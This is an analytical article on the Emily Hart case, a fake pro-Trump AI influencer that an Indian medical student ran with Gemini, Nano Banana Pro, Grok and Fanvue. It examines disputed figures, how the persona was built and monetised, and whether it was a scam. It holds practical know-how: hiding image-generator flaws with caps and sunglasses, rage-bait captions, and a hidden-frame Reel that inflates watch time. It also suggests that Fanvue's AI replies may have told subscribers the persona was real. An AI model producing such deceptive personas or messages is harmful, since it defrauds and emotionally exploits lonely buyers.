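# Emily Hart, the AI-generated pro-Trump influencer run by a medical student in India

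## What happened, and how much of it is confirmed

Emily Hart was a fictional American nurse who appeared on Instagram and Facebook in early 2026 as an ardent supporter of Donald Trump. According to the profile, she came from Buffalo and lived in New York City. The pictures showed a blonde woman in her twenties drinking beer, shooting at a rifle range or ice fishing in a bikini, and the captions attacked abortion, immigrants and liberals. A 22-year-old medical student in northern India, who goes by the pseudonym Sam, made the pictures and videos with AI tools and took the name and much of the life story from a chatbot. On 21 April 2026, the American technology magazine WIRED revealed that he was behind the account, in a report by its senior culture writer, EJ Dickson.

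Emily Hart was an AI-generated persona, a fictional person whose images, and often words, are made with AI tools and who is presented on social media as real. The account was aimed at supporters of Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement. Instagram had many similar accounts at the time. This one stood out because the man behind it talked, first to WIRED and later to a podcast, about how he built it, what he earned and what his customers wrote to him.

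There is a lot of detail but little proof. Most of the numbers in circulation come from Sam, who is anonymous and gave different numbers on different occasions.

### From January to August 2026

Sam had tried several other side jobs before creating Emily Hart, which he and Dickson discussed in KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, an episode of the San Francisco public broadcaster's technology podcast. Sam had tried online fitness coaching and drop shipping (taking orders for goods that a supplier ships directly to the buyer). He had also tutored, sold study notes for the US medical licensing exam, and made AI videos about the game Roblox for YouTube. He then came across an AI-generated blonde woman on Instagram who was in the military, posed with Trump and had a huge following, and he wanted the same.

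He did not name her, but the description fits Jessica Foster, an invented soldier. *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* (2026), a Washington Post report from 20 March published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, is about her. Her pictures show her beside a fighter jet and on a tarmac with the president. Sam's own first attempts, with an Indian woman and with generic pretty women, failed.

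He opened the Emily Hart Instagram account in January 2026. He says it took three weeks to reach 1,000 followers and one more week to reach 14,000 or 15,000. He sold explicit AI-generated pictures through Fanvue, a subscription site that accepts AI-generated creators, and also sold T-shirts mocking Democrats. Instagram removed the account in February for "fraudulent" activity, according to ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026), a detailed retelling of the WIRED report. The account therefore lasted at most 59 days.

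The public learned of this two months after the ban. The WIRED report and the entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI-Generated Influencer 'Emily Hart' Used to Scam MAGA Supporters* (2026), are both dated 21 April. The next day, the technology site Ars Technica republished WIRED's text as *Indian med student rakes in thousands with AI-generated MAGA hottie* (2026).

The Facebook page stayed up slightly longer than the Instagram account. It was still up when WIRED published its story and when a reporter wrote The Daily Beast's *Scammer Dupes ‘Dumb’ MAGA Men With AI Model*. The page appeared to be gone by the time of The Independent's *Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer* (2026), which was in circulation by the evening of 22 April, British time. The Independent did not say whether Sam or Meta, which owns both platforms, took it down.

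The story received new coverage in August. The episode notes of the podcast Close All Tabs (2026) date its two parts on Emily Hart to 12 and 19 August. Other outlets returned to the story that same week, including IBTimes UK, which published *MAGA's Ultimate 'Anti-Woke' Cheat Code Exposed After Thirsting Over AI Blonde* (2026) on 14 August. The exposure itself happened in April, although some accounts date it to August. By August, the Instagram account had been gone for about six months.

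### Sam, as he describes himself

Sam is in the last year of a five-and-a-half-year medical course and hopes to become an orthopaedic surgeon. He lives with his parents, grandparents, aunt and uncle, and told KQED that his family has "okay-okay money". His parents help with tuition and exam fees. The part of WIRED's article that Ars Technica republished describes him as broke, spending most of the money his parents gave him on licensing exams and trying to save for a move to the United States after graduation. He also mentioned travel and protein powder to KQED as uses for money.

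Sam estimated that an ordinary student job would pay about a dollar an hour, or roughly $100 a month for four hours a day. He also sees little chance of rising in India. The government reserves a share of public university places and state jobs for members of lower castes, based on caste, which is fixed at birth, rather than on a family's current income. Sam feels that this leaves middle-class families like his behind. Medicine was never his great ambition, but he saw it as a stable career and a way out of the country. He knew America from sitcoms and *Grand Theft Auto* and followed its politics. According to KQED, he had already passed the US licensing exam.

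He asked for a pseudonym because exposure could end his career and his chance to emigrate. That reason is believable, but the pseudonym leaves readers unable to check his biography. KQED's episode includes nothing about whether or how its makers confirmed his enrolment or exam results. The biography is plausible, but it is his own account, and he had just spent some weeks inventing another person.

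### What other people saw

There is solid evidence that the account existed and looked much as Sam describes it. Dickson began looking into Emily Hart at the beginning of the year, and details of the profile made her suspicious. She thought a woman so openly conservative was unlikely to have moved to New York City for college and stayed there. Dickson may well have seen the Instagram account while it was live. The Independent reported that the New York Post had also reviewed posts, and several outlets printed pictures from the Facebook page.

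Sam's claim to be the man behind it also holds up well, although he supplied the evidence himself. He gave WIRED the transcript of a conversation in which Gemini, Google's chatbot, recommended a conservative audience. A Google spokesperson told The Independent that in WIRED's examples someone had asked Gemini how to reach people of a certain political persuasion, and that it had "responded accordingly". This strongly suggests that Google accepts the conversation took place. Sam later gave KQED video clips of Emily Hart, which the podcast played, but they are much weaker evidence than the transcript because anyone could have saved them from a public account.

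The claim that the account was banned rests on WIRED's reporting. Meta's only statement in The Independent's article is a general one about labelling AI content, which doesn't mention this account or explain what "fraudulent" meant.

Sam's word is the only evidence for the view counts, the money, the hours he put in, the messages from fans, and his claim that he told paying subscribers Emily was artificial. Dickson and the podcast's host repeat much of this without attributing it to him, and retellings present it with even more certainty. IBTimes UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI* states as fact that the account's videos "pulled millions of views". Neither ThePrint's summary of WIRED's findings nor KQED's episode mentions a payment record from Fanvue or a screenshot of Instagram's statistics.

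Even the source of the follower count is uncertain. NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, prints the claim of more than 10,000 followers within a month as a quotation from Sam. But the sentence calls the persona "Emily Hart" and explains that Fanvue is a competitor of OnlyFans, the best-known subscription site for adult content. People don't usually talk about their own accounts like that. It reads like Dickson's narration mistakenly put in quotation marks. If so, the figure comes from a reporter and is somewhat more reliable than Sam's word alone.

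### The figures side by side

| | As WIRED reported in April | As KQED reported in August | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | More than 10,000 within a month | 14,000 to 15,000 after about four weeks | 3,800, from a user on X whom ThePrint quoted |
| Views | 3, 5 or 10 million for "every Reel" | 20 million in all; 10,000 to 50,000 for a successful Reel, 200 to 300 for an ordinary one | |
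| Earnings | A few thousand dollars a month | A few thousand dollars within days | |
| Working time | 30 to 50 minutes a day | 30 minutes to an hour a day | |

Sam's claims about views are the least reliable, because they are inconsistent. A Reel is a short Instagram video that the platform can also show to people who do not follow the account, so a small account can in principle draw a very large audience. If every Reel had drawn at least 3 million views, seven would have been enough to pass the 20 million that he later gave as his total after about four weeks, and he was making new material every day. But at the August figure of 50,000 views for a good Reel, 20 million views would take 400 good Reels, or about seven a day for the whole life of the account.

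Both sets of numbers can be roughly true only if "every" is false. The likeliest explanation seems to be that a handful of Reels drew millions of views, enough to account for the 20 million, while most drew 200 or 300, and that Sam told WIRED about his best days. The 20 million could also be inflated. Instagram's own statistics would settle the matter, but the account no longer exists.

The reported follower counts, "more than 10,000" and "14,000 to 15,000", are compatible, and both refer to about a month after the account started. A sceptic on X gave a much lower figure, writing that the account had 3,800 followers and posts with a few hundred likes, and doubted that anybody could earn thousands of dollars from that. This was a reaction to the WIRED story, so it dates from late April at the earliest. Instagram had removed the account in February, so the sceptic was probably not looking at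 the live Instagram account. The Facebook page, which was still up when the story broke, is an obvious candidate. The remark is therefore weak evidence against the Instagram figure, but if the sceptic was looking at one of Sam's pages, it suggests that Emily Hart's following outside Instagram was small.

Sam told WIRED that he made "a few thousand dollars a month." The phrase "within days of starting the account" comes from KQED's host, and Sam does not use those words in the episode. The monthly figure suggests a steadier income than he can have had, because the Instagram account that sent customers to Fanvue lasted less than two months. Unless sales continued long after the ban, he probably made between a few thousand dollars and about twice that in total. This was still a lot for Sam, since $2,000 would equal twenty months' pay from the student job he had turned down.

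The number of people who paid is unknown. Retellings of the WIRED report say "many" followers also subscribed on Fanvue but give no count. The Daily Beast wrote that "scores" of Trump supporters were tricked, while DT Next's *Aspiring Indian doctor scams MAGA fans with 'hot' model influencer* put the number of followers scammed in the hundreds. Neither figure has a visible source. The OECD entry's summary, which the OECD marks as AI-generated, mentions "financial and social harm" but gives no sum of money.

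### Errors that spread

No source close to the case supports a follower count above about 15,000 for Emily Hart. The largest mistake is to say she had millions, as both the Asia Business Daily's *'MAGA Influencer' Emily Hart* and the first line of BroBible's *Female MAGA Influencer Revealed To Be Male Med Student Using AI* do.

Most likely, someone mistook Sam's millions of views for millions of followers. A hurried reader could also have confused Emily Hart with Jessica Foster, since both are blonde. Foster's account did have a million followers, and The Daily Beast mentioned this at the end of its article on Sam. The difference matters for judging how important the case was, because an account with 15,000 followers is small by the standards of professional influencers.

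Sam was already in his final year of medical school, his parents were helping with the tuition, and he said he wanted money for exam costs, personal spending and a move abroad. Mediaite nonetheless reported that the income allowed him to put himself through medical school, and The Daily Dot called it more than enough to help pay for it. Several outlets have also overstated his position. He is a student who would like to train in orthopaedics, but The Asia Business Daily described him as a resident physician, and the earlier of the two IBTimes UK articles described him as an orthopaedic surgery trainee.

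### Sam since April

Sam told WIRED that he did not regret making Emily Hart, and The Daily Beast reported in April that he had gone back to focusing on his studies. In August he was still a final-year student. By then he and Dickson were describing how unpleasant the work had become. According to the notes to the second episode of Close All Tabs, he is sick of explicit photographs from strangers and insists that he does not deserve to be called a scammer.

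His plans to move to the United States are less clear. In April he was still saving in the hope of emigrating there. In August KQED's host said he wished to emigrate to "another country", and Sam said he "wanted" to do his postgraduate training in the US. The reading list for the second episode includes three articles on the visa trouble that foreign doctors face in the US and one on Indians leaving Britain. This suggests his plan had stalled or shifted to another country, though "wanted" is weak evidence because he tells most of his story in the past tense.

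## How the account was made, spread and turned into money

Sam used consumer tools to create pictures of a woman who did not exist, get Instagram to show them to strangers, and sell to those who liked them. He says it took at most an hour a day.

### Making the pictures

Sam used Nano Banana Pro, the image generator that Google offers through its Gemini chatbot. It creates a new image from a typed description or an uploaded picture.

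He thought his early attempt at an Indian influencer failed partly because the software made the woman look fake. He told KQED that this was because mainstream AI models learn from American culture, which is plausible, since image generators tend to do best with what appears most often in their training images. He also had a commercial reason to switch. Americans tip, and he found that Indian men did not spend money in the same way.

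According to ThePrint's summary of an X thread by Dickson, the WIRED reporter, Sam created Emily's face by feeding a picture of the actress Sydney Sweeney, who is popular with Trump supporters, into a custom AI tool. ThePrint does not name the tool, and nobody has reported that Sweeney agreed to this. The resulting face seems to differ somewhat from Sweeney's, because Dickson thought Emily looked a little like another blonde actress, Jennifer Lawrence. The Daily Beast lists both women as inspirations.

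Gemini supplied Emily's name and biography, along with advice on how to market her. Sam remembers the advice as being that a beautiful woman with no personality was not enough, and that followers had to feel connected to her before they would buy. The early profile was fairly generic. According to KQED, the account became political after the first few private messages, which came from Trump supporters in their sixties and seventies.

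A persona like Emily needs the same face in every picture, and image generators are not naturally good at this. Most of them start from random noise and turn it, step by step, into an image that fits the description. "Blonde nurse in her twenties with blue eyes" fits an enormous number of faces, so two runs with the same words will usually produce two similar but different women. A reference picture narrows the range a great deal, but the software still draws the face afresh each time, and small details shift, such as the hairline or the distance between the eyes.

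Image generators can get hair and eyes wrong even within a single picture. Hair is thousands of fine, crossing strands, and a generator that produces a convincing texture can still make a lock of hair blend into a collar. Eyes take up very few pixels in a full-length photograph, but people look at them closely and notice if the pupils have different shapes or the eyes point in slightly different directions.

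Sam noticed both faults and covered them up. He told KQED that he put a MAGA cap on Emily in nearly every image because the software rendered her hair badly. She wore black sunglasses, even while ice fishing, inside her home and at night, because Gemini could not get her eyes right. She presumably did not wear them in every picture, since both KQED and ThePrint describe her as blue-eyed. Hiding her eyes, eyebrows and hairline makes sense because only the nose, mouth and jaw then have to match from one picture to the next. Sunglasses indoors look odd, but they are less suspicious than a misshapen pupil because a real person might choose to wear them.

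The cap also showed Trump supporters at a glance that Emily was one of them, and it hid a part of the picture that might have revealed that she was AI-generated. When KQED's host suggested this, Sam agreed that the cap had helped in both ways.

Sam mostly avoided video and kept to still images. Five seconds of video at 30 frames a second is 150 pictures, and the face has to stay the same in all of them while it turns, blinks and talks. Sunglasses can't hide a mouth that moves wrongly. He did make some clips, and KQED played one in which Emily comes home to her tiny apartment after a 12-hour shift at Bellevue, a New York hospital. KQED's host found the video less convincing than the stills.

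This held him back less than one might expect, because a Reel needs no AI-generated video and can just show a still picture for a few seconds with a song over it. He said he made his most successful Reels this way.

### Captions and rage bait

The text was easier to produce than the pictures. Sam studied how Trump supporters talked online and told WIRED that every day he wrote something "pro-Christian, pro-Second Amendment, pro-life, anti-abortion, anti-woke ...". (The Second Amendment protects the right to own guns.) He told KQED that he held none of these views. Fox News' *She didn’t exist, but the money did* reprints the list.

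One caption listed reasons to unfollow Emily: "Christ is king, abortion is murder, and all illegals must be deported." Another used the language of gender identity to joke that liberals had been born intelligent and now identified as something else. A third, on a picture of Emily in a hot tub with a beer, claimed that Democrats objected to deportations because the government was deporting half of their voters. Dickson also remembers racist and transphobic memes, and KQED's host describes Reels set to John Denver's "Take Me Home, Country Roads".

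Sam called this strategy rage bait, meaning posts written to provoke anger. Supporters would agree with Emily, liberals would attack her, and in his view both reactions pushed the post to more people. The Daily Beast quotes him calling it "a win-win situation". The caption about unfollowing fits the strategy especially well because it directly challenges people who dislike Emily to reply.

Meta's own documents partly support what he said about how Instagram works. A ranking system is the software that selects which posts a platform shows to each user, based on signals such as viewing time and comments. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, a public description that the company updated in November 2025, two months before Emily Hart appeared, describes one such system. The system gathers Reels that a user might want to see and cuts them down to about 100. It then predicts what the user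 would do with each one, turns the predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring Reels first.

One of those predictions is how likely the user is to comment. Its signals include whose posts the user has commented on before, and whose in the past hour. Meta's list of signals doesn't distinguish angry comments from friendly ones. So a liberal who leaves an angry comment on one of Emily Hart's posts has, if anything, made Instagram more likely to show him her next Reel. Telling Instagram that he is not interested in a post has the opposite effect. The list is incomplete, though, and Meta could be measuring hostility without mentioning it.

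Comments may still matter less than Sam assumed. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has named watch time, likes and sends (forwarding a post to someone) as the three signals that matter most. Comments were not on his list, but the Social Media Today writer who reported his remarks suspected that they count indirectly, because people spend longer on a post while typing a reply. Mosseri also said that sends matter slightly more than likes when a post reaches people who do not follow the account.

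Rage bait could do well on both viewing time and forwarding, because people linger over posts that annoy them and send them to friends to complain. If Emily's captions helped the account spread, they may have done so mainly in these two ways, with the angry comments as a visible side effect. Sam could see that divisive captions got more engagement, but not how Instagram weighed each kind of engagement.

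### The hidden picture

Sam designed one kind of Reel to increase watch time. He adapted it from a TikTok trend of about two years earlier, in which people appeared in frumpy clothes and then, when the beat dropped, in full glamour. His version lasted four to six seconds and showed a picture of Emily in normal clothes, interrupted for an instant by a picture of her in a swimsuit. He told KQED that the swimsuit picture lasted "a millisecond", but it must have lasted longer, since a single frame of ordinary video takes about 33 milliseconds. Viewers tried to pause on it, failed and played the Reel again, four, five or six times.

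*Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026), a technical paper on short-video feeds, explains that clicks are much less informative there because videos play automatically. Likes and comments are informative, but most viewers leave neither. A platform can measure viewing time for everyone. The paper treats quick skips, partial views, complete views and replays as separate kinds of behaviour.

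Raw seconds would favour long videos, so researchers often divide by the length of the video. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a study of unwanted recommendations, uses this formula:

percentage watched = (viewing time ÷ length of the video) × 100

The result sometimes exceeded 100% in that study's data. *FlexRec* (2026), another paper on recommendation software, uses the same ratio as a stand-in for how interested the viewer was.

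Suppose a man plays a five-second Reel five times to look for the swimsuit. He has watched for 25 seconds, or 500% of the Reel's length. Someone who watches 25 seconds of a 30-second Reel has watched only 83% of it. By this measure, the first man appears about six times as interested.

Not everyone has to take the bait, either. Imagine that 100 people see the Reel, that 80 of them swipe away after two seconds and that the other 20 play it five times. The 80 contribute 160 seconds and the 20 contribute 500, which makes 660 seconds in all, or 6.6 seconds per person. The average viewer has apparently watched 132% of the Reel, although four out of five left almost at once. (The early departures would still count against it elsewhere, since Meta also predicts whether a user will watch for less than three seconds.)

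There is good evidence that Meta counts replays as viewing time. Meta's *Instagram Media Insights*, a guide for software developers, includes replays in the total time people spent playing a Reel. For Facebook, Meta's *Video Insights* says the average time watched can be greater than the length of the Reel for the same reason. These are definitions of the statistics that account owners receive, and Meta might discount replays when it ranks posts. But Meta says its Reels system predicts whether a user will watch more of a Reel than 95% of the people who watched Reels of the same length, based on the Reel's length and the time people have spent viewing it. That prediction fits Sam's trick closely, because few people watch an ordinary five-second Reel for 25 seconds.

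Sam says his ordinary Reels got 200 or 300 views, while the hidden-picture ones got 10,000 to 50,000, at least 33 times as many. These figures are hard to reconcile with the millions he claimed elsewhere. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of replays, because a Reel that promises a glimpse of a swimsuit might have done better even if nobody had needed to replay it.

The size of the audience is even less certain. Instagram defines "views" as the number of times people played a post, and "reach" as the number of different users who saw it. If every replay added a view, 50,000 views at five plays each would come from only 10,000 people. The trick would have inflated Sam's view count as well as enlarged the audience.

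In January 2026, the month in which Sam opened the account, engineers at Meta (2026) wrote that likes, shares and watch time on Facebook Reels are noisy signals and may miss what people actually care about. They had begun to use large surveys of users to correct for this. The surveys might not have reduced Emily Hart's reach much, because men who replayed her Reels to see her in a swimsuit could well have said that they found them interesting.

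### From followers to customers

Instagram paid Sam nothing, according to KQED. Fox News lists "engagement" among his sources of income, but Moneywise's *An Indian med student says he used AI* describes only two, subscriptions and clothing, and no account of the case mentions a payment from Meta. He used Instagram as free advertising to reach the men he then sold to elsewhere.

Sam sold Emily's content mainly on Fanvue because OnlyFans bans wholly AI-generated characters. Instagram is strict about nudity, so the public account showed her in bikinis, while the explicit pictures were reserved for paying subscribers. Google's software blocks explicit images, so Sam used Grok, an AI system developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, instead of trying to get around the block. According to KQED, he generated a couple of nudes, uploaded them, set a price and charged extra for the most explicit material.

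Subscribers also sent tips, which astonished Sam, who said he had never seen anyone tip in India. Men added $10 or $20 to what they had already paid, and one sent $50. By then, Instagram users were sending Emily 100 to 300 messages a day. Sam ignored most of them, but he made sure that Fanvue subscribers got replies because they paid to unlock messages. He did not have to write every reply himself, because Fanvue has an AI feature that composes replies from the earlier conversation.

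Subscribers paid even though the internet is full of free pornography and Sam, by his own account, told them that Emily was artificial. Dickson argues that subscribers to such sites pay for a sense of direct contact with the woman in the pictures. If that is right, the messages were at least as much the product as the nudes were, and they were also the part Sam could most easily automate. He still had to look at what subscribers sent back, which included videos of themselves masturbating.

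Sam also sold T-shirts for people who shared Emily's politics, including one that read "PTSD: Pretty Tired of Stupid Democrats." Moneywise reports Sam's estimate that clothing and subscriptions together brought in a few thousand dollars a month. No published report gives the income from each, the price of a subscription or the number of subscribers.

The account could support one student even if few of its followers paid. If each paying follower spent $20 a month on subscriptions, tips and messages combined, 150 of them would bring in $3,000 a month. Those 150 would be 1% of the 15,000 followers Emily Hart had at her peak.

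### What an hour was worth

Sam told WIRED that he spent "maybe 30 to 50 minutes of my day" on the work, according to NDTV. KQED gives a range of up to an hour. He never gave an exact income, so the figures below assume $3,000, a modest reading of "a few thousand". The middle column assumes he earned this every month, as he claimed. The last column assumes he earned $3,000 in total over 59 days, the longest the Instagram account can have existed.

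| Time spent each day | Hourly return at $3,000 a month | Hourly return at $3,000 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $200 | $102 |
| 50 minutes | $120 | $61 |
| 60 minutes | $100 | $51 |

By Sam's own figures, the Emily Hart account earned him 120 to 200 times the dollar an hour he expected from a student job. Even the lowest figure in the table is about 50 times that wage, so the account would still have paid far more even if he exaggerated a good deal.

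These are gross figures, before deducting any share that Fanvue kept, the cost of the T-shirts and any fees for the AI tools. They probably also leave out some of the work. KQED's half-hour to an hour is for creating content and may not include the time Sam spent on subscribers' messages, and neither estimate covers the weeks he put into accounts that failed. Dickson says Sam treated the persona as a craft and spent a lot of time perfecting it with Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with Sam's remark, quoted in ThePrint, that he was "basically doing nothing".

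The account lasted less than two months, so it would also be a mistake to multiply the monthly figure by twelve. Moneywise incorrectly writes that Instagram banned the account about a year after its launch, which would imply a total of about $36,000.

### The work that software replaced

Sam earned so much per hour because he avoided most of the usual costs. To produce the same material with real people, he would have needed a model willing to pose in a bikini on a frozen lake, a photographer, a writer who knew American politics, and someone to answer messages. He did the writing himself with help from a chatbot, and software did nearly all the rest.

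People could already run a fake influencer cheaply by stealing a real woman's photographs. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in 2023 someone turned a Trump supporter's pictures into a left-wing rage-bait account, and that in 2024 others made European influencers appear to be devoted followers of Trump. But someone who steals photographs can't have new ones taken to suit the account, such as one of the woman in a red cap, and she may find out and complain. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, told the newspaper that AI has helped such accounts multiply because they are easy to create, endlessly customisable and offer a clear way to make money.

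Failure has also become cheap. Sam's Indian influencer failed, as did his generic pretty women and, later, a liberal counterpart to Emily. If he had been paying a model and photographer, any one of these failures might have ended the project. Instead, he lost little more than time on each and could keep trying until something worked.

Even with AI tools, Sam needed a feel for his audience. Gemini could suggest a nurse from Buffalo, but he had to judge which captions and pictures would catch on. Dickson thinks only someone with a real interest in American culture could have made the account succeed, and she points to details such as ice fishing and Michelob Ultra, a light beer with a following among Trump supporters.

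That knowledge is not especially rare, however, and others have the same low costs. Dickson told KQED that Emily Hart probably did well partly because there was less competition at the time. If one student can run such an account in under an hour a day, thousands of other people can too. They will compete for the same men's attention and tips, so returns of $100 an hour are unlikely to last long.

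## Whether it was a scam

Most outlets took it for granted that this was a scam. The Daily Beast called Sam a scammer in its headline, and The Daily Wire, a conservative American news site, called him a con artist in *Indian Scammer Might Be Behind Your Favorite Hot MAGA Influencer*. The OECD lists the case in its incident database because the persona "deceived users and generated income", though it cautions that the database's entries do not represent its official views.

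Nobody disputes that Emily was invented or that Sam profited from her, but people disagree about whether men paid because they believed she was real. If they did, Sam took their money under false pretences, but if they knew she was invented, he was selling a kind of fiction.

### The accusation and the defence

Sam presented an invented woman as real to people he hoped would pay. She spoke to them like a girlfriend. In one clip that KQED played, she calls the viewer "handsome" and says how much she has missed him. The cap and sunglasses that covered the software's mistakes also count against Sam, because he said he added them to make the pictures "more believable".

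Some of the men who bought her pictures were lonely and confided in her. According to Dickson, some wrote that they hated their wives or had not shared a bed with them in years. Others had recently lost a parent or another relative they loved. Fanvue's software could write replies, so it may have answered some of these messages without human involvement.

Sam also enjoyed the deception, at least at first. He had accidentally set the location on Emily's Facebook profile to New Delhi, and a stranger asked her whether she had been to India. The man told her it was no place for a woman and made racist remarks, unaware that he was writing to an Indian. Sam told KQED it was "a little fun" to make a fool of such people. He had already told WIRED that Trump supporters were "super dumb" and "fall for it", which implies that he thought they were being deceived.

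Sam's defence is that he was selling pictures and his customers received them. The Independent reported that he told WIRED he did not feel he was "scamming people". He says Fanvue subscribers stayed after he told them Emily was artificial. Fanvue describes itself as an "AI monetization platform", so customers there had some reason to wonder whether Emily was real.

His business also lacked the usual features of a romance scam, in which the supposed lover typically invents an emergency, asks for money to deal with it and keeps promising to meet. There is no report that Emily asked anyone for a loan or a plane ticket. The payments Sam described were subscriptions, charges for explicit pictures and tips of $10 to $50, small enough that most men could stop whenever they liked.

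Human performers also deceive their customers by using stage names, inventing backgrounds and pretending to desire people they have never met. Customers usually understand that some of this is an act. Sam could fairly ask why an invented nurse is worse than a real model pretending to be a nurse. One answer is that the model is a real person, and her customers may be paying for that.

### What buyers knew, and when

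Sam didn't disclose on Emily's Instagram account that she was artificial. The Daily Beast and IBTimes UK reported that the posts carried no AI label, and KQED's host said the same of the account. The host added that Sam wasn't making money on Instagram, but this is a weak excuse, because he found the people who later paid him on Fanvue there.

Sam said, "If someone paid for my Fanvue, I used to disclose it." He said he wanted subscribers to know before they spent too much. When they sent tips, he replied that Emily was artificially generated. Taken literally, this means he told people after their first payment. Unless the profile page had already disclosed it or they had guessed, they first subscribed believing that Emily was real.

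Payments made before Sam corrected a subscriber's mistake should be judged differently from payments made afterwards. If a man paid $10 to join and spent another $10 on tips and pictures after receiving Sam's message, he was mistaken only when he made the first payment. Nobody has published how much of Sam's actual income came before and after the message, and Sam does not mention offering refunds to subscribers who had joined before learning the truth.

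The T-shirts are a separate case, because buyers who wanted a slogan mocking Democrats got what they wanted regardless of who sold it, while those who meant to support a young conservative nurse did not. No report says whether Sam told the buyers anything about Emily.

There are also reasons to doubt that Sam told every subscriber. In April, according to The Daily Wire, he argued that fans would probably have followed Emily even if they had known she wasn't real, because they might "like the sentiment of it". He was assuming that they did not know. He may have meant Instagram followers rather than subscribers, which would remove the contradiction. But neither The Independent nor The Daily Wire, which both report his denial, mentions that he told anyone. The claim appears in KQED's episode four months later, after people had called him a scammer.

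Dickson told KQED that people who bought Emily's content were asking "all the time" whether she was real or AI, before going on to talk about their day. If Sam told everyone soon after they subscribed, it is odd that so many still asked. They may have asked before his message arrived, missed it, or read it and hoped for a different answer.

The automated replies make it harder to tell whether this was a scam. Nobody has reported what Fanvue's software wrote when a subscriber asked whether Emily was real. If its replies stayed in character, a subscriber could have learned the truth from Sam and later received an automated message saying she was real.

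Sam and Dickson both say most customers did not mind. ThePrint repeats WIRED's finding that few fans "cared whether Emily was real". The evidence for this is thin. Sam told KQED that "two or three people" had written to say they thought she was AI but loved her Reels and would support her because she supported Trump. He added that many were like that. Those two or three had guessed the truth, so their messages don't show how people reacted when he told them. They also praised her Reels, which were free, and may never have bought anything.

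The fans who didn't mind that Emily was AI-generated forgave it because they approved of her politics. This is also awkward for Sam, because the politics were fake too. Telling fans that she was AI-generated would not have revealed this, since a sincere Trump supporter can also use an image generator. These fans may have had the most reason to feel cheated by him.

Dickson thinks the men were partly deceiving themselves for the sake of intimacy, and she doubts that most of them cared whether the woman was fake. She has seen more of the case than any other outsider, but she is inferring the motives of men whom neither she nor KQED quotes directly. A man who asks "Are you real?" and keeps paying may not care about the answer, or he may very much hope it is yes.

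Probably some subscribers knew Emily was AI-generated, some believed she was real, and others preferred not to find out. Those who knew got roughly what they paid for. If Sam disclosed the truth as he says he did, that limited what the believers lost, but it didn't justify how he got their first payment.

### Attachment to people known to be artificial

People can become attached to someone they know is artificial. *"My Boyfriend is AI"* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,506 of the most popular posts in a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members for people with AI partners. About a quarter of the posts described benefits such as less loneliness, and 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependence. The members knew they were talking to software, and some wore wedding rings to mark the relationship.

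Virtual influencers, computer-generated characters who advertise products on social media, can also attract followers without pretending to be human. In *Parasocial Interactions with Real and Virtual Influencers*, an older experiment with 179 people, Stein, Breves and Anders found no significant overall difference between a human influencer and a virtual one in how strongly participants felt they were interacting with the influencer.

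These findings make it believable that subscribers stayed after Sam told them the truth, as he claims. They are much weaker evidence about the men's first decision to pay. Members of the Reddit group knew their partners were AI, whether they chose one or drifted into the relationship, and they posted in a place that welcomed such relationships, while Emily's followers met what looked like a woman's account. Someone who has already formed an attachment may find it painful to give up when he learns the truth, so his staying doesn't prove that he would have subscribed if he had known from the start.

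*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this problem. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received sympathetic replies written by AI. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the replies. Those who believed this rated the replies as more empathic and supportive. Those who suspected that the supposed human had used AI felt less supported.

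The difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, the kind a man writing to Emily about a bereavement would have wanted. This is fairly strong evidence that people in general value a human author, even when the words are identical. It doesn't show that Emily's subscribers would have refused to pay, because the participants were not buying erotic pictures and had not spent weeks getting to know anyone.

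Knowing that a character is artificial does not make such attachments harmless, either. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. Those who used it mainly for companionship tended to report lower well-being, especially if they used it heavily and confided a lot. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out such characters, so the survey can't establish that the characters caused the lower well-being. Still, Emily's subscribers who confided in her resemble the users who tended to report the lowest well-being, and telling them that she was artificial would not have changed that.

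### "No regrets" and guilt

Sam's feelings seem to have changed between the two interviews. In April he told WIRED he had no regrets, and IBTimes UK reported he felt no remorse. In August KQED's host said Sam had begun to feel "really bad" soon after opening the Fanvue account, because he did not like deceiving people for money. Dickson also thought he felt guilty.

The two accounts can both be true, since a person can pity particular customers and still be glad of the money. According to Dickson, Sam was comfortable with an imagined audience of stupid men but less comfortable once they wrote to him as individuals with real problems. Accounts of his guilt come mostly from other people, though. In the first KQED episode, Sam describes his disgust at the explicit pictures and his habit of telling subscribers the truth, while the host and Dickson are the ones who speak of feeling bad or guilty.

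If Sam did feel guilty about deceiving subscribers, he must have thought that at least some of them had been deceived. He may have begun without telling anyone, felt uncomfortable and then started to disclose, which would also explain why buyers kept asking. This is only a guess, because Sam has not said when he first disclosed.

His decision to stop is poor evidence of remorse. Dickson thinks he burnt out quickly, which is plausible given what men were sending him. But the Instagram ban also cut off his supply of new customers, so he might have stopped then regardless of how he felt.

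### American consumer law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Its 1983 policy statement on deception sets out three requirements:

- a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead
- a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances
- a material point, meaning one likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does

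The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer lost money.

The Instagram account easily meets the first requirement because it showed lifelike pictures of a woman and gave her a job and a home. The second looks harder to meet because a nurse who ice-fishes in a bikini and sunglasses might make a careful person suspicious. But the FTC considers the seller's target audience, here largely older men. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is also enough, so Sam could not win merely by showing that most of his customers had guessed she was fake.

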